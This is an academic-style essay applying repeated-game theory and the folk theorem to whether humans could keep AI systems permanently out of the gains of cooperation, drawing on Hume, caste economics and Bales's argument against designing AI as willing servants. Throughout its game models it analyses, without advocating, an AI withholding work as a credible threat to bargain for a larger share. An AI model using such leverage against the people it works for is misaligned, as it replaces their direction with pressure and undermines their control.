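# The folk theorem and whether societies can exclude AI from cooperation indefinitely

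## Repeated games, the folk theorem and what it means to exclude an AI

The folk theorem is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others do. It concerns parties who deal with one another repeatedly. If they give enough weight to the future, they can sustain a very wide range of behaviour without an outside enforcer, from even-handed to lopsided exchange. Economists use it to explain, for example, how a cartel can keep its prices high when no court would enforce the agreement.

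People now also deal repeatedly with AI systems. Humans could cooperate with one another and keep AI systems from sharing in the gains, or they could include them. Under the theorem's conditions, both patterns can be self-enforcing. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a society could exclude AI indefinitely, but it does show that patience and self-interest alone will not decide the matter. Most of the theory was developed for people and firms, so applying it to AI requires some care in defining who counts as a party and what counts as exclusion.

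### A game of sharing and taking

Suppose one human and one AI system meet in a series of rounds. In each round, the AI either works or withholds its work, and at the same time the human chooses whether to share the proceeds or take them. If the AI works and the human shares, each gets 3. If the AI works and the human takes, the human gets 5 and the AI gets 1. If the AI withholds, there is nothing to divide and both get 0.

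| (human, AI) | AI works | AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Human shares | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Human takes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. The game does not specify what the AI's payoff would consist of. It could be computing time, progress on a goal its designers gave it, or something like welfare.

Game theorists call the single interaction the stage game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per party, such that no party can gain by changing only its own. This stage game has exactly one equilibrium. The AI does better by working whatever the human does, getting 3 rather than 0 if the human shares and 1 rather than 0 if the human takes. Given that the AI works, the human does better by taking, getting 5 rather than 3. So if the two meet only once, the human takes and the AI works, which is also the human's favorite outcome.

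Each party also has a floor, its minmax payoff, which is the most it can secure for itself when all the others act to hold it down. The human's minmax payoff is 0, because the AI can withhold. The AI's is 1, because the worst the human can do is take, and the AI's best response to that is to work, which gives it 1. Each side's outside option, withdrawing from the interaction, gives it 0.

When the meetings have no fixed end, the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 3δ². The factor can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. If a relationship has a one-in-three chance of ending after each round, δ is 2/3 even if both parties are perfectly patient.

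Taking forever is an equilibrium of this repeated game. The human cannot improve on 5. The AI gets 1 a round and would get 0 by withholding, with no later gain, because the human would keep taking regardless. This equilibrium exists at every value of δ and does not require threats or memory.

A human who shares gives up 2 in every round, so sharing has to be backed by a threat. The crudest threat is for the AI to withhold forever after the first time the human takes. The human then chooses between 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and 5 once with nothing afterwards. When δ is at least 2/5, sharing is at least as good as taking, and the strategies form an equilibrium. But the threat isn't credible, because once the human has taken, the AI would have to accept 0 in every later round when it could get at least 1 by working. A human who understood this would take and expect the AI to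 go back to work.

To rule such cases out, game theorists use a stricter standard called subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players would find their threats worth carrying out if the occasion came. Formally, the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

A milder threat passes this test. If the human takes, the AI withholds its work for one round, and then both go back to sharing and working. The human is supposed to take during the punishment round, but gains nothing because there is nothing to take. If either party deviates from this plan, the punishment round starts over.

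Take the human's side first. The two streams of payoffs are:

- keep sharing: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …
- take once: 5 + 0 + 3δ² + …

The payoffs are the same from the third round on, so sharing is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

The AI must also find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment. In the punishment round it faces these streams:

- withhold as planned: 0 + 3δ + 3δ² + …
- work after all: 1 + 0 + 3δ² + …

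If the AI works during a punishment round, it gets 1 from a human who is taking, but then has to go through the punishment round again. Withholding is at least as good if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Neither player gains from any other deviation. In a sharing round the AI already gets its highest payoff, and in a punishment round the human gets 0 either way and could only prolong the punishment. So when δ is at least 2/3, sharing and taking forever are both subgame-perfect equilibria of the same game.

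The construction needs both the restart and the human taking during the punishment round. Without the restart, the AI would get 1 by skipping the punishment and return to sharing at once, so it would never punish anybody. If the human shared during the punishment round, the AI could get 3 instead of 1 by breaking off the punishment. Its condition would then become 3δ ≥ 3, which no discount factor below 1 meets.

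If the punishment is two rounds of withholding, the human complies when δ is at least about 0.46, but the AI carries out the punishment only when δ is at least about 0.58. Sharing can therefore survive with somewhat less patience than a one-round punishment requires. A third round deters the human more, but it raises the AI's threshold to about 0.69 because the AI also loses by withholding for longer.

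### The theorem and its history

There are many possibilities besides always sharing and always taking. For example, the human might share in even rounds and take in odd ones, for average payoffs of roughly 4 and 2. The folk theorem describes the whole set of possibilities. Rasmusen (1992) says loosely that an infinitely repeated game has "many different equilibrium outcomes", and observes that the work lies in defining "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". Different definitions give different theorems, so the literature contains a family of folk theorems.

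The folk theorem covers average payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the parties can produce them by mixing stage-game outcomes over time. They are individually rational if every party gets more than its minmax payoff. In the share-or-take game, the feasible pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 3) and (5, 1). Individual rationality rules out the pairs that give the AI 1 or less, which leaves a smaller triangle with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 1).

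The basic result circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it, which is why it is called the folk theorem. In its original form, it states that every feasible and individually rational set of payoffs is the outcome of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players discount the future little enough. The proof again uses the crude threat. Everyone plays their part until somebody deviates, and the others then hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. The resulting loss outweighs any momentary gain. The threat has the same defect as before, because the punishers may not want to carry it out.

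Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat without this weakness. If any player deviates, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. The threat is credible because no player gains by deviating from such an equilibrium on their own. However, the result is narrower, because it covers only outcomes that every player prefers to the stage-game equilibrium.

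Friedman's method does not help the AI in the game of sharing and taking. The only stage-game equilibrium is take and work, which the human prefers to every other outcome, so the AI cannot protect a fair arrangement by threatening to return to that old, unfair one. It has to be able to do something that leaves the human worse off than the old arrangement did.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed that credible threats can sustain the full range of outcomes if players do not discount the future at all. Sorin (2023), in a history of Aumann's work, explains that for a threat to be credible, the punishment must itself be an equilibrium after any history of play. Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein had players punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out the gain, punish any punisher who shirked, punish those who failed to punish the shirker, and so on.

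*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows by example that this ladder of punishments can break when players discount the future. In the example, a punisher loses 2 a round and the victim gets 0. It therefore takes a heavier threat to make the punisher act than it took to deter the victim, and a heavier one still to make the next punisher act. Rounds far in the future count for too little to supply these growing threats.

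Their own theorem avoids the ladder. With two players, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the minmax payoff has a threshold below 1. For any discount factor above that threshold, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are exactly that pair. Achieving the exact pair requires a public randomising device, such as a coin that both can see, but without one the players can come as close as they like by alternating between outcomes. If either player deviates, both minmax each other for a set number of rounds and then return to the original play. If either fails to carry out the punishment, those rounds start again. The one-round withholding worked through above is the shortest version of this construction.

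Taking in every round gives the AI exactly its minmax payoff, so it falls just outside what the theorem covers. It is still an equilibrium because it repeats the stage-game equilibrium. The theorem does cover nearby arrangements. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain one that pays the human 4.99 and the AI 1.01 just as well as an equal split.

With three or more players, the result also requires what Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality, which means that the set of individually rational payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. This condition is needed because in a larger group it may be impossible for all players to keep one another's payoffs down at the same time, so those who carry out a punishment need a small reward afterwards that does not also go to the offender.

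Their counterexample has three players, each choosing one of two options. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Because all three always get the same payoff, the punishers can't be rewarded without also rewarding the player they punished.

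Fudenberg and Maskin describe the games in which this happens as "quite degenerate". A real society with many humans and many AI systems is unlikely to be one of them, because it is usually possible to favour one member without favouring all. Rewards for punishers can protect AI systems from being cheated, but they can equally support norms that punish humans who include AI in cooperation.

### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

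According to *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, repeated interaction can sustain cooperation when individuals care enough about future outcomes, know enough about what others did to hold them to account, and do not know when the interaction will end.

The thresholds already computed depend on patience. When δ is 1/2, none of the withholding schemes above works. Withholding for one round is too weak to deter the human, and withholding for two rounds loses the AI more than it gains.

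The AI can respond only to what it notices, so a human who can take while appearing to share faces no penalty. Mistaken observation also does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a cartel whose members see the market price fall and cannot tell whether somebody cheated or demand dropped. If they copy each other's last apparent move, a single misreading sets off endless retaliation.

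A folk theorem can hold even without perfect observation. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) proved one for AI systems that advise large populations of clients. These systems learn about play only through their clients and don't find out which system advised the other side. Every feasible and individually rational outcome can still be sustained as an approximate equilibrium, in which no system could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

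Cooperation is hardest to sustain when the players know which round is the last. In that round the human takes, because the AI has no later round in which to punish it. In the round before, the AI can no longer reward good behaviour with future sharing, so the human takes there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the human takes in every round.

People don't strictly follow the theory when they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. In each round of this game, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperate for a while, but learn with experience to defect earlier. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs (2026)* reports a version in which nobody told the players, which were language models, when the game would end. Average cooperation stayed between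 89 and 95 per cent through round 15. Conditional cooperation can be equilibrium play when the end is unknown, so the result fits the theory, but it does not show that the models cooperated because they reasoned about the future.

There is also a theoretical solution to the problem of the final round. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a long but finite game recovers nearly the whole range of outcomes if each player sees even a small probability that the other is "crazy", meaning committed to punishing even when doing so is against that player's interest. Which outcome it recovers depends on the kind of craziness that players suspect.

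In the share-or-take game, every one of these failures works against the AI. Impatience, poor observation and a known end each remove sharing as an equilibrium, while taking remains one in all three cases. This result depends on the payoffs. If the AI gets −1 instead of 1 when the human takes, its best response to taking is to withhold, its minmax payoff is 0, and taking forever is no longer an equilibrium at any discount factor. Friedman's simple threat also starts to work, because the stage-game equilibrium now gives both players 0, and sharing can be sustained when δ is at least 2/5. Much therefore depends on whether a bad deal is still better for the AI than no deal, and a rising outside option would shift that comparison in the AI's favour.

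Threats of punishment can also be implausible. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that this happens when carrying out the threat would hurt the punisher too, because after the offence both sides would rather negotiate and forgo the punishment. They found that in many games this strictly limits the cooperation that can last.

The objection applies to the share-or-take game. In the punishment round both parties get 0, and both would gain by skipping straight back to sharing. If the human expects the AI to agree to that, the threat of punishment does not deter the human. A different penalty would not help, because the AI gets its 3 only when it works and the human shares, so anything that pushes the human's average below 3 also lowers the AI's payoff. The problem does not arise for taking forever, which involves no punishment. An AI that could bind itself not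 to renegotiate would be in a stronger position, but the game as defined does not include that ability.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem only lists possible outcomes and doesn't predict which will occur. It allows equal sharing, near-total taking and every mixture between them. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026) accordingly lists extortion alongside cooperation and generosity among the behaviours that repeated interaction drives. Something outside the theorem must determine which equilibrium the parties actually play, whether history, habit, salience, bargaining or moral conviction. This is called equilibrium selection, and the game theorist Ken Binmore uses a theory of fairness to explain it.

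The theorem implies that an unfair arrangement need not collapse, because the losing side may have no better option than to accept it. It also implies that self-interested humans might share with an AI without being forced to, if the AI can withhold cooperation and the relationship is likely to continue.

### Three kinds of exclusion

An excluding equilibrium is one in which humans cooperate with one another but take from AI, or refuse it the benefits of cooperation. The theory allows this because a strategy may depend on anything the players can observe, including what kind of partner they face. If every pair of humans follows the sharing rule with its one-round penalty, and every human takes from every AI, no human or AI gains by changing strategy alone. Even if humans always treat one another well, this gives them no incentive to treat AI well unless something links the two.

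In exploitation, the case worked out above, the AI takes part in the interaction and works, but gets only as much as is needed to keep it working. No equilibrium can leave it with less than its minmax payoff. The exploiters also have a reason to continue the relationship, because they benefit from the AI's work.

Under a refusal to deal, by contrast, humans do without the AI's work and the AI does without anything humans could offer. Suppose the human in the game can also refuse, which gives both players 0. Against an AI that is ready to work, refusing leaves the human 5 worse off, so a single human with no other concerns would not do it. There is an equilibrium in which the human refuses and the AI withholds, and neither can end it alone. But it is fragile, because if either thinks there is any chance that the other will switch, switching is worth a try.

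A lasting refusal therefore needs a motive from outside this game. Humans might judge the AI dangerous, or fear other humans' disapproval. Even if nobody uses it, the option to shut the AI out completely lowers the AI's minmax payoff from 1 to 0, so arrangements that leave it worse off than constant taking become possible.

In the remaining kind of exclusion, people do not count the AI as a player at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. To predict what the rock will do, the kicker needs to know its mass and the slope. The person will try to get out of the way, may kick back, and will act on guesses about what the kicker will do next, so the kicker has to consider what the person is thinking. Humans who treat an AI like the rock are playing a game among themselves, in which the AI is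 part of the environment and its payoff is not considered. The folk theorem guarantees the AI no minimum payoff in that game, because only players have a minmax payoff.

That description is correct for a pocket calculator but factually wrong for an AI that changes what it does according to how people treat it, and people who make this mistake can end up worse off. A human who saw the AI in the share-or-take game as a machine with a fixed output would expect 5 every round and couldn't explain the rounds that brought 0.

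People can count somebody as a player without granting them a fair share. A general thinks carefully about how the enemy is likely to respond, but owes the enemy none of the spoils. So people could come to see AI systems as strategic parties and go on exploiting them, perhaps more skilfully. The argument that exploitation will break down because the AI can make it unprofitable does not apply to humans who refuse to deal with AI and are willing to accept the losses. Evidence that people respond to an AI's threats also doesn't show whether they think they owe it anything.

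### What makes an AI a player

An entity needs little to count as a player in game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an agent as an entity with preferences, and many theorists infer preferences from consistent choices rather than from any inner state. They want the theory to cover "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country". Saying that an agent chose an action means that it took that action when another was available, even if it didn't deliberate, consciously or otherwise.

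To be a player in a repeated game, an AI needs goals, at least in the minimal sense that its behaviour reliably favours some outcomes over others. If it is equally likely to work whatever the outcome, a human has no way to reward or punish it.

It also needs memory, but the one-round penalty requires a record of only the previous round. If that round was share and work, or take and withhold, the players share and work in the next one. After any other outcome, they take and withhold. A system that retains nothing from the previous round cannot follow even this rule unless someone keeps the record for it.

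The last requirement is that the AI can respond in a way that matters to the other players. The AI has leverage in the game because the human gets 0 when it withholds. If the AI could not withhold and always worked, the human could count on 5 in every round. The human's minmax payoff would then be 5, so no arrangement that gives the human less could be an equilibrium, and the only remaining outcome would be the human taking in every round. An AI that never withholds is outside the strategic game, however capable it is, and so is an AI that does withhold but whose work humans can replace without loss.

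Fairly simple programs have met this standard for more than a decade. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had 58 people play four different games of 50 to 57 rounds against other people and against algorithms, without telling them which was which. One algorithm, S++, which switches among a set of ready-made strategies based on how well each performs, did about as well against people as people did against each other. Two copies of S++ playing each other earned more than two people did.

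In the game of Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other yields. Two copies of a program each began by trying to gain this advantage. They moved to equal terms only after both had failed, sometimes after more than 50 rounds. This is a small example of equilibrium selection between two programs.

It is less obvious who the player is, because many people and software agents may rely on one underlying model. Shaki and colleagues treat the system that gives the advice as the strategic actor and the clients as carrying out its strategy.

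That changes behaviour even in a single round. In their prisoner's dilemma, one system advises 90 per cent of the clients and another advises the remaining 10 per cent. The large system's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate. The small system's clients mostly meet the large system's, so it tells them to defect. The small system's clients lose 0.4 on average, while the large system's lose 2.3. In their model a system's payoff is the total payoff of its clients, so it plays on their behalf, and including it in a cooperative arrangement would mean including them. The question of excluding AI arises only for a system with something of its own to gain or lose, even if only progress on an assigned goal.

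A player in a repeated game does not have to be conscious. We can treat a bee, a firm or a country as a player without deciding whether it has experiences. Whether an AI has moral standing is a separate question, and several philosophers deny that consciousness settles that either. *Artificial Persons (2026)* collects their views. Semler (2024) argues that a system can have the core capacities for moral agency without conscious experience. Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2021) argue that at least some moral rights do not depend on consciousness, and Ladak concludes that an AI with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing even if it is not conscious.

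If those writers are right, the goals that make an AI a player may also be part of what gives it a claim to fair treatment. But a being that suffers can have such a claim even if it can't remember or respond, and so can't be a player, while a trading program can be a player without having any claim.

### Stable and wrong

An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior, but it can still be bad for everyone involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two customs at traffic lights. In some cities, drivers rush through on yellow and pause before moving on green. In others, they slow down on yellow and start immediately on green. Each custom is stable because a driver who breaks it alone risks a crash. The second custom lets more cars turn each time the lights change, but far more cities have the first.

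Taking forever is not wrong in that way. Sharing and taking both produce a total of 6, and moving from taking to sharing gives the AI 2 more and the human 2 less. So nobody can object to the taking equilibrium by saying that everyone would be better off without it. The objection has to be that the AI is owed more than 1, and the payoff table can't support or refute that. The table also can't show whether sharing is justified. If an AI has no interests that count morally, a stable custom of giving it 3 moves 2 in every round from the human to something that has no use for it.

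Organized crime holds together in the same way as merchant guilds, wage negotiations and international trade agreements. The press release for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, lists all four among the institutions whose existence repeated games help explain.

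## The view that exclusion can last

An unfair arrangement between humans and AI could last because AI systems are unable to resist it, because humans penalise one another for departing from it, or because developers build AI systems that do not want a better one.

### Beings who cannot retaliate

The argument from weakness is older than game theory. In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), David Hume argued that people have rules of justice only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining conditions in which the rules would be useless. If nature supplied everything without limit, people would have no need for property. After a shipwreck, nobody thinks it a crime to grab whatever will save them.

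Hume then imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humans would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could have no property, because they would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. He would not call this a society, because he thought a society requires some degree of equality.

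In the share-or-take game, Hume's creatures correspond to an AI that cannot withhold its work and so has no leverage. Excluding such an AI requires no ideology or agreement among humans, so the exclusion can last as long as the AI lacks leverage. An AI system may be in much the same position as Hume's creatures, however well it reasons, if its operators can stop, retrain or replace it at will.

Gentle usage may involve substantial duties. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019) argues that Hume did not regard duties of humanity as weaker than duties of justice. Hume's examples of duties of humanity include a father's duty to look after his children and a rich man's duty to help people in need. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of duty differ only in what causes the feeling of obligation. People feel they should feed a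 child because of natural sympathy, but they feel bound to repay a debt because they see the value of a general rule.

However, nothing forces the stronger party to carry out a duty of humanity. Hume wrote that compassion and kindness would be the only check on human power over the creatures. Humans could treat AI gently for centuries while still excluding it, and they could stop treating it gently at any time.

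Hume's remarks on colonialism suggest how weak that check can be. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of the Americas had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals, and that Europeans had then thrown off all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" implies that the Europeans were mistaken and did owe these peoples justice. Sugden finds Hume uncomfortable here, and notes that he never explained why the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. A theory that ties justice to the power to retaliate has trouble explaining the injustice wherever the Europeans did have overwhelming force.

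The philosopher David Gauthier accepted a similar consequence in 1986. He defended justice as mutual advantage, the view that rules of justice are those that leave each party better off than they would be without the rules. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier conceded that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He also acknowledged that this conflicts with conventional morality. Peter Vanderschraaf, among others, thinks that a theory of justice can't be right if it denies such people any benefit. This is an objection to the theory as an account of justice, but the theory could still be correct as a prediction of what self-interested parties will do.

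An AI that works is closer to Hume's case than to Gauthier's. Gauthier's examples are beings with nothing to contribute to a joint venture. The AI in the share-or-take game produces everything there is to divide, and its only weakness is that it can't punish anyone for taking what it produces.

Hume's other example is the position of women, who have some influence. He wrote that men are physically strong enough to keep women in subjection if they stay united, but that women are usually able to "break the confederacy". This suggests that exclusion depends on the excluders staying united when the excluded group has something to offer.

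### Norms that punish inclusion

People who exclude a group may keep doing so because each fears being punished by the others. The economist George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) models this with the Indian caste system. Whoever breaks the caste rules becomes an outcast, and so does anyone who goes on dealing with an outcast. A forbidden transaction in a caste society therefore "changes the subsequent behaviour of uninvolved parties", Akerlof wrote, whereas most economic models assume that a deal between two people has no effect on how anyone else deals with them.

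*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic models, describes how the idea of pollution spreads the penalty. A person who accepts food or a favour from someone of a "polluted" caste is considered polluted too.

Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, reduced the logic to three quantities: what a person gains by breaking the rule (n), the direct punishment from the authorities (k), and the harm from ostracism (d). A person who expects everyone else to comply will also comply if n is less than k + d. This can be true even when k is zero, so the rule can survive without a ruler who enforces it.

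In Basu's example, a king demands one unit of goods from each subject. Each subject owns a stock of one good and needs some of every other good. A subject is disloyal if he refuses to pay or if he trades with someone disloyal. Anyone who refuses expects to lose every trading partner, so everyone pays, even if the king himself would do nothing more than show displeasure.

The other subjects would cut off someone who refused to pay, because any subject who traded with him would expect to lose all her other partners. Basu shows that this fear is well founded if there are at least three people and the king's displeasure harms them even slightly.

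People who enforce such a rule need not believe in it. Basu compares his model with an example from the Czech writer Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer displays a Communist slogan. The greengrocer wants to avoid trouble, and so do the superiors who would harass him for refusing. Basu claims only that such a system is logically consistent, not that Havel described Eastern Europe accurately. Humans could likewise exclude AI even if hardly any of them wanted to.

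A variant of the share-or-take game, worked out here with invented numbers, shows how much such a rule can sustain. Suppose an AI works better when humans treat it well, so that sharing now gives a human 6 and taking still gives 5. The AI gets 3 and 1, as before. Each human now has a selfish reason to share. Two humans each deal with an AI on these terms, and in every round they also play a prisoner's dilemma with each other:

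| (first human, second human) | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The humans follow a rule that links the two games. They take from the AIs and cooperate with each other as long as both have always done so. After any breach, they defect against each other forever. They also share with the AIs from then on, because sharing gives them a higher payoff and no longer puts their cooperation with each other at risk.

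Keeping the rule gives each human 5 from the AI and 3 from the other human. A human who is going to break it does best by breaking both parts at once, which brings in 6 from sharing and 5 from defecting. After that the human gets 6 and 1. The two streams are:

- keep the rule: 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + …
- break it: 11 + 7δ + 7δ² + …

A player who breaks the rule gains 3 now and loses 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses have a present value of δ/(1 − δ), so exclusion holds when δ is at least 3/4. The threat is credible because sharing with the AIs while defecting against each other is an equilibrium of the combined stage game.

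If the humans included the AIs and kept cooperating with each other, each human would get 9 a round instead of 8. This would take less patience to sustain, since it only requires a δ of at least 1/2. So when δ is 3/4 or more, both inclusion and exclusion are equilibria, and under exclusion each human gives up 1 every round to deny each AI 2. A human who thinks the rule is foolish will still obey it as long as they expect the other human to enforce it.

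Pressure from third parties can also fall on the weaker side. In another of Basu's models, a landlord offers a labourer a job on bad terms and announces that he will stop buying from the local merchant if the merchant serves a labourer who has refused. The landlord is the bigger customer, so the merchant would comply. The labourer then accepts terms that leave him worse off than if he could ignore the landlord and keep trading with the merchant.

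An AI that depended on one company for computing time and worked for another could face the same pressure. Basu admits that the landlord might gain nothing by carrying out the threat once the labourer had refused, so this equilibrium may not be subgame perfect, which is a stricter standard.

A thought experiment about the folk theorem gives an extreme example of an enforced arrangement. A hundred prisoners each control a dial that runs from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius, and the temperature in the prison is the average of the dials. They all want it cooler, yet everyone sets 99. If anyone sets a lower number, everyone sets 100 in the next round as punishment. If anyone fails to do so, the punishment continues for another round.

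A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 lowers the temperature to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees, but then suffers one extra degree in the next round. A prisoner who shirks the punishment gains 0.7 degrees and also suffers one extra degree later. If δ is at least 0.7, neither is worth doing, and the prisoners can stay at 99 degrees forever in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Critics reply that this arrangement is extremely fragile. If two prisoners set their dials to 30 and leave them there, the temperature is 98.6 even if the other 98 set theirs to 100. Everyone is then better off than before, so others have reason to join the two. The definition of equilibrium considers only one person deviating at a time, and in this case two are enough to break it.

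Exclusion by ostracism can be harder to break than the prison equilibrium. Rebels who turn down their dials cool the prison whatever the others do, but two people who share with AI in a large society may lose the cooperation of everyone except each other. Akerlof showed that a coalition can escape the rules of caste, but only if it is large enough to replace the partners its members lose. Basu adds that a society can treat trying to organise such a coalition as disloyal, which makes it dangerous to go first.

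Caste is evidence that exclusion can persist even when it is economically costly. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of marriages in India are within caste. It also describes a study of 120 north Indian villages, where custom discourages high castes from sharing water with low castes. Low-caste farmers had yields 45 per cent higher in villages where low-caste people owned the irrigation water than in villages where high-caste people did. The custom presumably also costs the high-caste owners money, because they lose potential buyers.

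Hoff (2016), in *Caste system*, describes caste as an institution in which each person may gain by conforming because others conform, and warns that abolishing such an institution by law may not change behaviour. But more than fear of ostracism sustained caste. Hoff and Pandey describe how British colonial governments wrote it into law and administration and made it more rigid, so the history does not show how long the norm would have lasted without state support.

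### AI systems that want to serve

In all the cases so far, the excluded party would prefer to be included. People have often used ideologies of subordination to try to remove that preference, with limited success. High-caste religious texts taught that each social class had an inborn role. Yet according to Hoff and Pandey, the castes once called Untouchable do not regard themselves as impure, and they tell stories in which their community lost a high position through an accident or a trick.

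AI developers have a more direct method, because they can shape what a system wants while building it. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) considers future AI systems that matter morally and are designed as willing servants. A willing servant wants to satisfy human desires and wants nothing that conflicts with this. Bales assumes that these servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and are free to leave. He thinks people will be tempted to build them, because they would do the chores without needing a wage.

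In the share-or-take game with the original payoffs, the human gets 3 from sharing and 5 from taking. Suppose the developers build an AI that gets 3 from working, whatever happens to the proceeds, and 0 from withholding. It can secure 3 in every round by working, and no arrangement can give it more. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium it therefore works after every possible history, including one in which the human has always taken. Since taking never leads the AI to withhold, the human takes in every round. This is the only equilibrium outcome at every value of δ, whereas the folk theorem normally allows a wide range.

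This AI could withhold its work but never has a reason to. Its payoff also gives it no grounds for complaint, since it does as well when humans take as when they share. A defender could say that this arrangement isn't exclusion. Bales describes a similar argument, that if the servants enjoy serving and humans benefit, creating them might seem good for everyone. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended willing AI servitude, though he was uncertain about it.

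Bales disagrees because he thinks such a design would impair the AI's autonomy, its ability to govern itself. Everything a willing servant wants depends on what somebody else wants. For example, it wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares such a servant to a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill, a wife so devoted to her husband that she buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he chooses. Most readers think she lacks proper self-respect, even though she has some desires of her own and a pure servant would have none.

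Bales's other objection concerns where the desires come from. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so an outside cause can't be enough to destroy autonomy. He considers two ways of telling harmful causes from harmless ones. According to Alfred Mele, desires implanted at creation are a problem if their owner can't in practice shed them. A willing servant could not shed its wish to serve, because it has no other desire that would give it a reason to try. Bales prefers to ask whether the creator respected the created being's agency, and he thinks building someone to serve one's own wishes fails that test.

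One reply is that the servant has lost nothing. Without the design it would not exist, and a happy life in service may be no worse than no life. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. He gives the example of a man who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat better. He also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's life were worth living.

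The argument relies on contested theories of autonomy, and Bales accepts that he may be applying human standards to beings for whom autonomy does not matter or requires something different. He also claims only that there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, which other considerations could outweigh. If he is right, developers have a moral reason not to build such systems, but the arrangement is no less stable, because the systems themselves would never object to it.

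But the stability depends on a very exact design. Suppose the AI ends up with a slight interest of its own, so that it gets 3.5 when the human shares and 3 when the human takes. If it withholds for one round after the human takes, with the same restart rule as before, it now loses 3 immediately and gains 3.5 a round later. If δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86, that penalty is credible and sharing is an equilibrium again. A patient AI could therefore bargain for its share even if it cared only a little about the result.

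### Monitoring and willing punishers

Unlike an arrangement based on designed preferences, punishing people who include AI requires humans to watch one another. This is one of its main weaknesses. In the game with two humans and two AIs, suppose a human shares in secret and goes on cooperating with the other human. The first human gains 1 in the current round but, if discovered, loses 1 in every later round. The discounted total of those losses is 3 when δ is 3/4 and 9 when δ is 0.9. The rule therefore deters secret sharing if the chance of discovery in each round is at least one in three in the first case and one in nine in the second.

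A patient society thus needs some monitoring, though surprisingly little. How much it gets would depend on how people cooperated with AI. A company that paid an AI in computing time would leave records, but a person who privately kept a promise to one might not.

People who have absorbed a norm may follow it even when nobody is watching. Hoff and Pandey describe a field experiment in rural India in which men were less willing to accept a day's work if it included even ten minutes on tasks associated with other castes, particularly lower-ranked ones. They argue that caste identity affects behaviour independently of material incentives. If people developed a similar aversion to dealing fairly with AI, exclusion could last with little monitoring. The models of ostracism don't explain how such an aversion would arise.

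For exclusion to last, humans must also be willing to punish people who include AI. After a breach in the game above, the punisher gets 7 a round instead of 8, and both humans would do better to forgive and start again. Farrell and Maskin's objection about renegotiation, which undermined the AI's threat to withhold, therefore applies to the threat of punishment too.

The humans can fix this by making the offender compensate the other human. For two rounds, the offender cooperates while the other human defects, and both continue to take from the AIs. If the offender refuses, the two rounds start again. The other human now gets 10 a round during the punishment, so they have no reason to cut it short. This version works when δ is at least about 0.82. But the two humans would still gain by agreeing to drop the rule, since each would then get 9 every round.

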